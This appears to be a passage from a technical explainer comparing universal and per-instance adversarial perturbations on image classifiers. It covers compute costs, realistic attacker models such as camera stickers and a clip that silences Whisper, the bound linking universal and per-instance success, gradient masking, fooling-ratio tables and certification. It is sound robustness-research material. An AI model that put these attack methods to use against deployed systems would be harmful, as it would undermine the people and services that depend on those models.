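Li and colleagues' universal search needs about a fourteenth of the gradients that a per-instance attack needs for all 50,000 pictures, but a tester who only wants to estimate a success rate can attack a random sample. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average. With 1,000 random pictures, the 95% margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points in either direction, and a per-instance test uses less than a third as many gradients as the universal search. Cinà and colleagues use a random 5,000 ImageNet pictures, which would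 give a margin of about 1.4 points. At that size, the universal search uses about 30% fewer gradients than the per-instance test. The two need the same number of gradients at 3,520 pictures.

Which method takes less computation depends on the settings, and a supporter of either could choose favorable ones. Shafahi and colleagues' search needs half as much computation as the per-instance test on 1,000 pictures. But if a few steps are enough to fool an undefended network, as Li and colleagues say, a ten-step attack on 1,000 pictures needs 10,000 image-gradients, a fifth of what Shafahi and colleagues use.

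Defended networks are harder to test per instance, because a short attack can fail where a longer one would succeed. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 passes per picture, or 1,000 ordinary steps, so a single attack on 1,000 pictures may take a million image-gradients. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 passes per picture, and their own combinations of attacks have budgets of 4,000 to 12,000. At AutoAttack's upper limit, 1,000 pictures would take up to 3.8 million image-gradients, more than ten times as many as Li and colleagues' search. The universal attack takes less compute here, but most of the extra compute for per-instance testing goes toward a more reliable estimate of robust accuracy, which a fooling ratio does not replace.

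A universal test also requires computation beyond a single search. Li and colleagues ran their search five times to measure the spread, and the five runs together take 1.76 million image-gradients. Tuning can take even more computation. Liu, Feng and colleagues varied the two cut-offs of their method in steps of about 10% on each network, and a full grid with ten values for each cut-off would require 100 searches.

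Universal attacks aren't necessarily fast, because computing time also depends on the algorithm. When Shafahi and colleagues ran their method and the original 2017 algorithm on the same 5,000 pictures for ten rounds, theirs took 482 seconds on Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and 953 seconds on VGG-16. The 2017 algorithm took 9,856 and 6,076 seconds, and its perturbations were weaker.

### When reuse pays

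A universal attack takes little computation per picture when someone uses the same perturbation many times. Li and colleagues' search averages about seven image-gradients per picture over 50,000 pictures and about a third of one over a million, while a 100-step per-instance attack needs 100 for every picture. This matters to anyone who has to produce attacked inputs in bulk or keep attacking a live stream. *TOG* (2020), on attacks against real-time object detectors, describes a universal perturbation that the attacker computes in advance, leaving almost no computation to do during the attack.

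Reuse across models is less helpful for measurement. A tester could compute v on one network and try it on twenty others without computing more gradients, but this measures transfer as well as robustness. Li and colleagues' perturbation for AlexNet, built with real pictures, changed 97.0% of AlexNet's labels but only 33.4% of ResNet-152's, while a perturbation built for ResNet-152 changed 91.5%. Testing with only the AlexNet perturbation would therefore make ResNet-152 look much more robust than it is. Reuse also isn't special to universal attacks, since a tester can save the pictures from a per-instance attack and test other models on them.

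Adversarial training is a better example of reuse, because the model changes only a little from one step to the next. Per-instance training with a seven-step attack needs seven gradients to alter each image and an eighth to update the network. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep one perturbation throughout training and update it once per step, so they need two gradients instead of eight, and they report the same fourfold reduction. They also tried computing both updates from one backward pass, which removed almost all the extra computation but made the network less robust. On AlexNet, accuracy under universal attack was 42.0% with separate updates and 28.3% with the combined one, compared with 3.9% for a normally trained network.

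### Who has to use a single perturbation?

Xu and Singh's point about real attackers holds however much computation a test takes. They call it "overly conservative" to assume an attacker who tailors the change to each input when the real one cannot. Training a network to resist stronger attackers usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Networks that Xu and Singh trained for provable resistance to universal perturbations only were up to 10.3 percentage points more accurate on clean pictures than networks trained with methods for per-instance attacks. A designer who is sure that attackers can only use one perturbation can keep the extra accuracy.

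Computing time alone is a weak reason to use one perturbation for every image. Shafahi and colleagues' timings imply roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds per gradient for each image, although they processed images in batches, which is faster than handling them one by one. At that speed, a ten-step attack would take a fifth of a second or less, which is too slow for every frame of a video but fast enough for many other purposes. More often the difficulty is access, because an attacker who tailors a perturbation must see the input before it reaches the model and be able to change it in time.

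An attacker who puts a sticker on a camera lens can't tailor the perturbation to each frame, because the sticker has the same effect whatever the camera points at. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed small dots on transparent film, photographed the same scene with and without a dot, and used the photos to model how a dot blurs and tints the image. They then searched for the positions and colors of up to ten dots that would make a network mistake one kind of object for another. In tests on real video, with five pairs of original and target classes, the network gave the target label about half the time. In a digital simulation on ImageNet, a sticker design cut accuracy on street signs from 64% to 18%.

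These attacks were universal only within one class of object, so the results aren't comparable with a fooling ratio over all of ImageNet. They also used a different budget, since a translucent dot can change some pixels by far more than 10 levels while leaving most of the image unchanged. A network's fooling ratio under the usual ℓ∞ budget may therefore be a poor measure of its resistance to stickers. A tester who wants to imitate a real attacker has to match the changes the attacker can make as well as the number of perturbations.

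Sound is another example, because an attacker who plays a recording before someone speaks cannot know what the person will say. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a fixed 0.64-second clip that imitates the internal marker that Whisper, a speech recognition model, uses to end a transcript. When the clip came before a speech recording, Whisper transcribed nothing in over 97% of cases. The attack is specific to Whisper models, and *Muting Whisper* suggests transcribing with several different models as a defence.

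A compromised device can also apply one change to every input. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, simulated a chip on which malicious code adds a universal perturbation after the picture has entered, so software that checks incoming pictures for such patterns would miss it. A faulty sensor, with a scratched lens or stuck pixels, also disturbs every input in the same way, but the disturbance isn't optimized to fool the network. The worst-case fooling ratio is therefore an upper limit on the damage from faults within the perturbation budget, and tests with typical faults would give a better idea of what to expect.

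Even where a shared perturbation is the right assumption, physical limits can change the result a lot. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) studies systems that recognize a person's activity from how the body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. When the researchers required the shared perturbation to be physically realistic, its average success rate fell from 59.1% to 30.3% on one dataset and from 72.3% to 20.5% on another.

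Road signs are a less clear case. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tests stickers that go in the same place on every street sign. An attacker may prefer this approach because it saves effort to use one design for the whole town. But signs don't move, and an attacker who has to visit each one anyway could bring a different sticker for each type, so a defender should test both shared and type-specific stickers.

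It is wrong to assume a single perturbation when the attacker chooses the input and has time to work on it. Carlini and colleagues' examples of such attackers include a spammer trying to get an email past a filter, someone trying to pass off an explicit image as safe, and the author of a malicious program. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* lists malware detection among the systems that universal attacks threaten, and a reusable attack would help criminals who produce malware in bulk. But someone with one program to hide can spend days tailoring changes to it, and the changes can be large as long as the program still works. A detector with a fooling ratio of 5% could still miss that program every time. By contrast, an attacker who needs many different answers from a chatbot has little use for a technique that works only once.

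## How are universal and per-instance success rates related?

A per-instance attacker can choose the same perturbation for every picture, so the best possible universal attack can't beat the best possible per-instance attack at the same budget and with the same definition of success. A high universal fooling ratio therefore shows that the model is also vulnerable to per-instance attacks, but a low one doesn't show that it is robust to them. If a universal attack beats a per-instance attack in a test under these conditions, the per-instance attack isn't working properly.

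### The inequality

Let s(x, u) be 1 if the attacker succeeds by adding perturbation u to picture x, and 0 otherwise. Let U be the highest success rate that any single perturbation within the budget can reach, and let P be the success rate of an attacker who chooses the best perturbation for each picture:

U = max over u of [ average over x of s(x, u) ]

P = average over x of [ max over u of s(x, u) ]

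If success means a changed label, U is the worst-case fooling ratio. Now take any perturbation u. On each picture, s(x, u) is at most the maximum over all perturbations, because u is one of the candidates. Averaging over the pictures preserves this, so the success rate of u is at most P. That holds for every u, including the best one, and therefore:

U ≤ P

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove the same relation for the loss. They also show that the highest average loss under universal attack is at least the average loss on clean images, because a perturbation of zero is always within the budget.

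The gap between U and P can be very large. In the earlier example, 50 perturbations each fool the model on a different 2% of the pictures. If the attacker has no others to choose from, U is 2% and P is 100%. If no single perturbation fools the model on more than a share U of the pictures, then k perturbations together fool it on at most k × U, so an attacker needs at least P/U perturbations to reach P. In the example that is 50. If U were 80% and P were 100%, two might be enough.

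An attacker can also share each perturbation among a few pictures. Mummadi and colleagues divide a batch into groups of s pictures and compute one perturbation per group. With s = 1, this is a per-instance attack. Doubling s by merging pairs of groups cannot raise the highest average loss an attacker can reach, because each group could already have used the shared perturbation on its own. They train networks on these shared perturbations, which take about as much computation as per-instance ones. They warn that a perturbation computed for a small group overfits to that group and may not work on other pictures. If the search finds the best perturbation for the group, the group's loss is still an upper bound on the universal loss.

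Xu and Singh also connect universal and per-instance success rates by allowing only perturbations that fool at least k pictures. As k rises, fewer perturbations qualify, and the worst average loss falls towards the universal loss. Their training method, based on k = 2, tests each picture with perturbations computed for other pictures in the batch, so it puts less pressure on the network to remove weaknesses that affect only one picture.

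The inequality requires the same budget on both sides. A per-instance success at a budget of 4 is also a success at 10, but not necessarily the other way round, so a universal attack at 10 can have a higher success rate than a per-instance attack at 4 without contradicting the inequality. Both rates must also count the same outcome over the same pictures. In the first made-up example, one perturbation had a fooling ratio of 65% over all pictures and a success rate of 60% over those that the model originally labelled correctly. A per-instance success rate of 62% over the correctly labelled pictures would be consistent with both figures, even though it is lower than the fooling ratio.

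### Why one perturbation may not be enough

Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 input values by +1 or −1 and adds the results, then outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, an attacker can move the total by up to 10,000 in either direction. Half the pictures are cats and half are dogs, the model labels them all correctly, and every total lies between −10,000 and 10,000. A per-instance attacker can then fool the model on 100% of the pictures by lowering the total of each cat and raising the total of each dog.

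A single perturbation moves every total by the same amount. If it lowers them, the model can mistake cats for dogs, but dogs move further from the boundary, so the fooling ratio is at most 50%. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to distinguish a universal direction from a universal perturbation. An attacker who can choose whether to add or subtract the same pattern fools the model on every picture. This takes two perturbations, the minimum that P/U allows.

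The 50% limit depends on the test set as well as the model. If 70% of the pictures were cats, the highest possible fooling ratio for the same model would be 70%. The limit also depends on the number of classes. In a linear model with many classes, a universal perturbation adds a fixed amount to the score of each class, so it can't change the prediction for pictures already assigned to the class that gains the most. The fooling ratio can therefore be at most 90% with ten equally common classes, and 99.9% with a thousand. Real networks aren't linear, so these limits aren't strict for them, but they suggest that a universal attack could have a much lower fooling ratio on a two-class detector than on an ImageNet classifier, even if both models are equally fragile.

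A shared perturbation can also exceed the budget when the pictures don't need opposite changes. Suppose that one picture changes label when it moves 8 units in a certain direction, another changes label when it moves 8 units at right angles to the first, and both boundaries are flat. Under an ℓ2 budget of 10, each picture has an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation that fools the model on both would have to move 8 units in each direction, so its length would be at least √(64 + 64), or about 11.3, which is over the budget.

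Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, consider two images that can each be misclassified under some allowed perturbation, but never under the same one. A program that checks each image separately finds that both are vulnerable, but it cannot prove that every allowed perturbation leaves at least one of them correctly classified. A program that computes a certified bound on universal attacks therefore needs to consider the images together.

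### What a high or low ratio proves

Any search for a universal perturbation gives a lower bound on U, and therefore also on P. In the 2017 experiment, one perturbation changed 77.8% of VGG-19's labels, so we know without running a per-instance attack that a per-instance attacker with the same budget could change at least that many.

A low fooling ratio proves much less. The search may have missed a better perturbation, in which case U is higher than the measured ratio. Even if the search found the best one, P could be anywhere between U and 100%. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network that resisted universal attacks well, but a per-instance attack still made it mislabel most pictures.

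The inequality also provides a check on the per-instance attack. Suppose a universal attack succeeds on a share u of the pictures, and a per-instance attack with the same budget succeeds on a smaller share p of the same pictures. Since u ≤ U ≤ P, the per-instance attack must have missed successful perturbations for at least a share u − p of all the pictures. The tester can correct part of this error by trying the universal perturbation on every picture where the per-instance attack failed, and counting a success if either attack works. This takes one forward pass per picture and no gradients.

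### When the universal attack wins

Shafahi and colleagues published results in which the check fails. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, and attacked them at an ℓ∞ budget of 8. R-FGSM is the fast gradient sign method preceded by a random step, and PGD took 20 steps. The table shows the share of images each network still labelled correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

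| Attacks used in training | Universal attack | FGSM | R-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 51.0% | 95.2% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| R-FGSM | 57.0% | 97.5% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

One universal perturbation made the second network mislabel 49.0% of the pictures, while FGSM, which could have used the same perturbation, caused only 4.8% errors. A tester who ran only FGSM would wrongly conclude that the network was almost immune. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The network also labelled only 91.42% of clean pictures correctly, which was another warning sign because it meant that FGSM had made the pictures easier to classify.

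The likely cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker. According to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), this can happen when a designer, on purpose or by accident, removes the gradients, makes them too small or adds noise to them. Shafahi and colleagues note that training with FGSM can make the gradient very small near unmodified pictures, which is where FGSM computes it. A universal search takes many steps and averages over many pictures, so it probably has a better chance of escaping these flat regions.

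*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists several checks that rest on the same logic. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one, a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, and random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. A larger budget should also increase success, reaching 100% when the perturbation is unlimited. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) turned such checks into measurements. The networks that showed signs of gradient masking included ones trained with single-step attacks at a budget of 16/255 and two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

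Masking can affect universal attacks too. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) tested networks after quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. They used 2, 3 or 4 bits for the hidden layers and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. On CIFAR-10, universal perturbations computed on the quantized networks produced error rates of about 54% to 63%. Perturbations computed on the original network, or on versions pruned after training, produced error rates of 67% or more on the same quantized networks.

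A perfect white-box search would have found those stronger perturbations, since they were within its budget. So the lower figures came from a failed search, and a tester who relied on them would have overestimated the robustness that quantization gave. Matachana and colleagues found no such effect on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images.

*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) reports a similar result for per-instance attacks on quantized networks. Two gradient-based attacks barely reduced accuracy, but salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did. This also suggests masking, but it would contradict the inequality only if the noise stayed within the gradient attacks' budget.

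A per-instance attack can pass the check and still be weak. On the undefended network in the table, R-FGSM reduced accuracy to 7.3%, slightly below the universal attack's 9.2%, but PGD reduced it to zero. The check catches a per-instance attack only when a single shared perturbation can beat it.

### Why the gap is often small

On that undefended network, the universal attack's success rate came within ten percentage points of PGD's, even though it had to use the same pattern on every picture. This would be very hard to explain if each picture needed a change in its own direction.

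Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to change CaffeNet's label for most ImageNet pictures. They got this figure by multiplying the distance to the nearest boundary by the square root of the number of input values, so dividing by that square root gives a typical distance of about 50. By a rough calculation, if the boundaries were flat and each picture needed a change at right angles to all the others, a perturbation of length 2,000 could change the labels of about (2,000 / 50)², or 1,600, typical pictures, which is about 3% of the 50,000 in the validation set. Their universal perturbation of that length changed 85% of the labels.

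"Universal adversarial perturbations" explains the difference between universal and random perturbations by the directions of the decision boundaries. For each of many images, the paper computes the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses, so it is called a boundary normal. The paper rescales the normals to length 1, puts them in a matrix and computes its singular values, which show how much of the total lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For random vectors, these values decline slowly. For CaffeNet they fell quickly, so most of the normals lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input.

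To test this explanation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared three perturbations of length 2,000. Random noise changed 10% of the labels. A random vector from the subspace of the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of the labels on pictures they had not used to find the subspace. The optimized universal perturbation changed 85%.

The second figure is close to what we would expect if the boundaries were flat. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions typically extends about 2,000 / √100, or 200, along any given direction, well above the distance of 50 to the boundary. But about half the time it points away from the boundary, and sometimes it falls short, so the success rate would be about 40% if the normals lie entirely in the subspace. In the full space of some 150,000 dimensions, a random vector of the same length typically extends only about 5 along any given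 direction, so the pictures whose labels changed under random noise were presumably much closer to a boundary than most.

This still doesn't explain how one perturbation can reach a fooling ratio of 85%. If decision boundaries are flat, a pattern that pushes one picture across a boundary is likely to push another away from it. In their follow-up analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that shared normals are only part of the explanation, and they attributed most of the vulnerability to the curvature of the boundaries. Their theorem for flat boundaries guarantees a direction that works if the attacker can choose the sign for each picture, but for deep networks the guaranteed perturbation may be quite large.

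A boundary is positively curved when it bends around the picture, as a circle bends around a point inside it. Suppose the boundary is part of a circle with a radius of 1,000 and the picture is 50 units inside it. Moving sideways, at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, crosses it after √(1,000² − 950²), or about 312 units, in either direction. The same move would never cross a flat boundary. Because the perturbation works with either sign, one perturbation can work for many pictures if their boundaries all curve along the same direction.

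Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10 pictures. From 100 training pictures, they computed the directions along which the boundaries curved most on average. The boundaries were almost flat along random directions. They then drew random vectors from the subspace of the most curved directions. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of new pictures, at a fifth of the length required for random noise to fool the network on most pictures. The original 2017 algorithm achieved a similar ratio but needed at least 2,000 pictures. Vectors from the subspace of boundary normals did not reach such high ratios.

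The curved directions were also partly the same in different networks, which helps explain transfer. But *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) lists shared low-dimensional structure in the boundaries as only one of several proposed explanations. It adds that researchers have found it harder to explain why adversarial perturbations are common, universal and fragile at the same time.

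Researchers have also used the idea of a shared direction outside images. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) studies neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals. One of its two universal attacks avoids a long gradient search by computing a principal component, the single direction that best summarizes the sensitivity of many samples.

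If shared curvature makes universal attacks strong, a defence that flattens the boundaries should weaken those attacks. Adversarial training reduces the average curvature, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020). This average covers all directions, so it doesn't show whether curvature also falls in the few shared ones. Still, the reduction is a reason to expect a wider gap between universal and per-instance success rates in defended networks, so a tester shouldn't assume the gap is as small there as in undefended networks.

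### Do universal attacks find the same weaknesses?

Two attacks can have similar success rates but exploit different things. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) correlated the attacked picture's scores with the perturbation's, as Li and colleagues did, but also with the clean picture's. The higher correlation suggests whether the clean picture or the perturbation dominates the network's response.

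Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary pictures, adding the two pictures in each pair together. VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two pictures in 445 cases, and in 96% of these, the scores for that picture correlated more strongly with the scores for the sum. They then added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" to a picture. The resulting scores followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the clean picture. When they added a per-instance perturbation instead, the clean picture had more influence on the scores than the perturbation did, but the label still changed. On its own, the network responded to this perturbation much as it would to noise. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, whereas a per-instance perturbation forms features only in combination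 with its picture.

This conclusion holds less well for untargeted universal perturbations, the kind that fooling ratios usually measure. In the untargeted example, the perturbation still had more influence than the picture, but by a smaller margin.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested whether universal and per-instance perturbations contain information that helps to classify ordinary pictures. They took pictures from ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, chose a random target label for each, added a perturbation that pushed a network towards that label, and relabelled the picture to match. For example, a picture of a dog might get a faint "bird" perturbation and the label "bird". Because the targets were random, only the perturbations connected the pictures to their new labels. The researchers then trained a new network on these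 pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

The new network labelled 74.5% of the ordinary pictures correctly with per-instance perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations therefore contain some of the same useful information, but much less of it. Park and colleagues also varied the number of pictures that had to share a perturbation. The new network's accuracy stayed between 57% and 62% with two, four or eight pictures, then dropped to about 34% with 16 and about 22% with 32. It fell by less than three more percentage points between 32 and 256 pictures. Using more similar pictures made little difference. Accuracy rose only to 27.1% when Park and colleagues built universal perturbations from a single narrow class, such as one breed of dog.

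Per-instance perturbations worked no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept some of their effect. The most effective patches of a universal perturbation also looked more like the target class to a human viewer, with shapes that resembled dog and cat heads or car outlines. But per-instance perturbations transferred better to two other networks, a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, for every target class.

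Park and colleagues studied only targeted attacks. They expect untargeted universal perturbations to behave similarly, because these usually push most pictures towards a single label too. But Zhang and colleagues found a weaker result for untargeted perturbations, so this expectation may be wrong.

These findings weaken the claim that a universal attack gives a more representative view of a model. Matachana and colleagues write that universal perturbations exploit "systemic vulnerabilities of the target model, rather than input-specific sensitivities". Universal perturbations may well exploit systemic vulnerabilities, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that per-instance perturbations do too. If per-instance perturbations exploited only accidents of individual pictures, a new network could not learn from them to classify 74.5% of ordinary pictures, and they would not transfer so well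 to other models. They seem to exploit general features that the network has learned, many of which a universal attack misses because no single pattern can use them on every picture.

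## How much of the fooling ratio comes from the attack rather than the model?

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a universal perturbation that changed VGG-16's predicted label on 78.3% of images. By 2025, researchers had found one within the same perturbation budget that changed 98.4%. A measured fooling ratio is only a lower bound on the worst case, so a network can seem to become more fragile simply because search methods have improved.

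### Scores since 2017

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for attacks that build v from real pictures. All use an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. NAG trains a generator, and Cosine-UAP uses a cosine-similarity loss. DF-UAP comes from Zhang, Benz and colleagues' 2020 paper on the influence of images and perturbations, AT-UAP from Li and colleagues, and SGA from Liu, Zhong and colleagues. DM-UAP is the newest. The table leaves out AlexNet because the 2017 figure usually listed for it belongs to CaffeNet.

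| Method | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| NAG (2018) | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| DF-UAP (2020) | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Cosine-UAP (2021) | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| AT-UAP (2022) | 90.8% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 91.5% |
| SGA (2023) | 90.6% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| DM-UAP (2025) | 93.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 92.9% |

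In 2017, ResNet-152 had a fooling ratio 5.7 percentage points higher than VGG-16's, so VGG-16 looked like the more robust network. With NAG, the gap grew to 9.7 points. Every method in the table since 2020 has fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-152, by 4 to 7 points. The order of GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 reverses five times down the table.

VGG-16's fooling ratio rose by 20 points between 2017 and 2025. Under any single attack, the four networks' ratios differ by at most 13 points. So the choice of attack can affect the fooling ratio more than the choice of network.

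The best results place the worst-case fooling ratio between 98.4% and 100% for VGG-16, and between 92.9% and 100% for ResNet-152. These ranges overlap, so the present order of the two networks isn't certain. A perturbation that changed 99% of ResNet-152's labels might reverse the order again.

Recent gains have also taken much more computation. DM-UAP trains v on slightly altered copies of the network as well as altered pictures. For each picture, it computes ten gradients to adjust the network, ten to adjust the picture and one to update v. Over 20 passes through 10,000 pictures, this adds up to 4.2 million gradients, about twelve times as many as Li and colleagues' search. The average fooling ratio over five networks rose only from 94.9% to 95.9%. A 100-step per-instance attack on all 50,000 validation pictures would need 5 million gradients, so the universal attack now saves little computation.

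### Different copies of one network

The rise in VGG-16's fooling ratio measures progress in attacks only if every test used the same network. But "VGG-16" is the name of a design, and two people who train it separately get different weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Li and colleagues used PyTorch, a software library that offers ready-trained copies of common networks, and compared their results with figures from the 2017 paper. Those figures may come from copies with different weights.

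Results for GD-UAP show how much such differences in set-up could matter. Lee and colleagues list fooling ratios of 90.0% for VGG-16 and 45.9% for GoogLeNet, which makes VGG-16 look far more fragile. In Li and colleagues' paper the figures are 63.1% and 71.4%, so GoogLeNet looks slightly more fragile instead. Different weights could explain the disagreement, but so could different preprocessing, artificial training inputs or stopping rules.

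Running the 2017 algorithm on the newer copies would separate these causes. Liu, Zhong and colleagues' figure for AlexNet doesn't separate them, because the original paper tested CaffeNet instead. The 2017 results may also partly reflect the target ratio the researchers chose.

The fooling ratio also varies widely when the network stays the same, so different weights can't explain all of the variation. Li and colleagues tried several kinds of training input for v. With plain grey images, the ratio was 51.1% on VGG-16 and 26.1% on ResNet-152. With Gaussian noise added, it fell to 30.6% and 19.5%. Their full method with real pictures reached 97.5% and 91.5%. Changing the training input and method therefore raised the ratio by as much as 67 points on VGG-16 and 72 points on ResNet-152.

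### Fewer pictures, or none

Without real pictures, an attack can miss much more of a network's vulnerability. The table compares several data-free attacks with DM-UAP, which uses real pictures. AAA first creates artificial pictures that represent each class. PSP-UAP, Lee and colleagues' method, trains v on crops of v itself. The GD-UAP figures are the ones Li and colleagues list.

| Attack | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
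|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | 87.0% | 63.1% | 37.3% |
| AAA | 89.0% | 71.6% | 60.7% |
| AT-UAP without pictures | 96.7% | 94.5% | 73.2% |
| TRM-UAP | 93.5% | 94.3% | 67.5% |
| PSP-UAP | 91.8% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| DM-UAP, with real pictures | 97.2% | 98.4% | 92.9% |

With GD-UAP, ResNet-152 seems far more robust than AlexNet, with a fooling ratio 50 points lower. The gap shrinks to about 24 points with AT-UAP and 6 points with PSP-UAP, so most of ResNet-152's apparent robustness came from the weakness of the early attacks. That results differ so much between data-free attacks is also a problem for Li and colleagues' claim that such attacks focus on a model's "real vulnerability".

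Without pictures, AT-UAP's fooling ratio is 18 points lower on ResNet-152 but less than half a point lower on AlexNet. A tester with no pictures would therefore overestimate ResNet-152's robustness relative to AlexNet's.

The newest attack isn't always the strongest. PSP-UAP has the highest data-free ratio on ResNet-152, but AT-UAP does better on AlexNet. A tester who runs several attacks should use the highest ratio for each network, if all the attacks were run on the same copy of that network.

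The fooling ratio also depends on how many pictures are used to build the attack. The 2017 algorithm's ratio on GoogLeNet was 78.9% with 10,000 pictures but just over 30% with 500. The choice of method matters much more when pictures are scarce. Zhang and colleagues report that with 500 pictures, DM-UAP raised the fooling ratio by 12.1% on average over the best earlier method. With 10,000 pictures, its average white-box advantage over SGA was less than one percentage point.

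### Luck in the search

Even the same attack gives a different fooling ratio each time it is run. Li and colleagues ran AT-UAP five times on each network. On ResNet-152, the fooling ratio averaged 91.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.78 points.

A test on 50,000 pictures also has sampling error, because another set of pictures would give a slightly different result. For a ratio of 91.52%, the standard error is:

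√(0.9152 × 0.0848 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12 percentage points

A paper that reported only this error would give a 95% range of about 91.3% to 91.8%, which describes how precisely the test measures one particular perturbation. Running the search again could plausibly give a ratio anywhere from about 89% to 94%. This wider range assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, and it accounts for estimating the mean and spread from only five runs.

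SGA's fooling ratio of 92.86% on ResNet-152 is 1.34 points above AT-UAP's mean. This doesn't show that SGA is the stronger attack on this network, because another run of AT-UAP could easily score as high. The gap is nearly eight standard errors, but those account only for sampling error, not for variation between runs.

AT-UAP's mean fooling ratios for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 differ by 6 points, and the standard deviation on VGG-16 was only 0.08, so chance doesn't explain why the two models changed places in the ranking. Chance could explain the order of GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, whose means differ by 0.7 points.

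A small spread between runs doesn't mean the search has come close to the worst case. On VGG-16, AT-UAP found perturbations of almost equal strength in five runs but missed stronger ones each time. DM-UAP's fooling ratio was 0.92 points above AT-UAP's mean, a gap of more than eleven of AT-UAP's standard deviations.

The mean is the most useful figure for an attacker who will run the search only once. The best run is better for estimating the worst case, because its perturbation is within the budget and any attacker could use it. If the spread is roughly normal, the best of five runs should be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, or around 92.4% on ResNet-152. The tester should choose that run, like any other setting, without using the final test pictures.

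### A limit from above

Running more attacks can only raise the lower bound on the worst-case fooling ratio. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every allowed perturbation, including those no attack has found.

The simplest way to guarantee a level of accuracy under universal attack is to take each picture separately and try to prove that no allowed perturbation makes the network mislabel it. The share of pictures for which the proof succeeds is a lower bound on that accuracy. This bound is often far too low, because there may be no single perturbation that makes the network mislabel all the remaining pictures.

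Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, use the fact that all the pictures must share one perturbation. This is a form of relational verification, which proves statements about a network's outputs on several inputs at once. Their method has three steps:

1. Treat v as a single unknown that the attacker adds to every picture. The pictures themselves stay fixed.
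2. For each picture and each wrong label, find a linear lower bound on the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. The program replaces each curved or bent step in the network with straight lines that enclose it, and carries these lines through all the layers.
3. Search for the one v that leaves the fewest pictures with a positive bound against every wrong label. The network must classify at least that share of pictures correctly under any allowed v.

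The bound for picture i and wrong label j has the form:

margin of picture i over label j ≥ aᵢⱼ · v + bᵢⱼ, for every v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

Suppose two pictures have only two possible labels each, and v is a single number between −1 and 1. The margin of the first picture is at least 2v + 1, and the margin of the second is at least −2v + 1. The separate method certifies 0% accuracy on this pair, because each bound can fall to −1, the first at v = −1 and the second at v = 1. But the first bound is positive whenever v is above −0.5, and the second is positive whenever v is below 0.5. Every v meets at least one of these conditions, so the network must get at least one picture right, and the joint method certifies 50%.

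The last step is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The number of whole-number unknowns depends on the number of pictures and classes, not on the size of the network. This makes the search feasible, although a larger network can still loosen the linear bounds.

Zeng and colleagues tested pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, 100 at a time. At a budget of 8/255, the joint method raised certified accuracy on a small four-layer network from 40.7% to 52.0%. On their largest MNIST network, both methods certified 0% at that budget.

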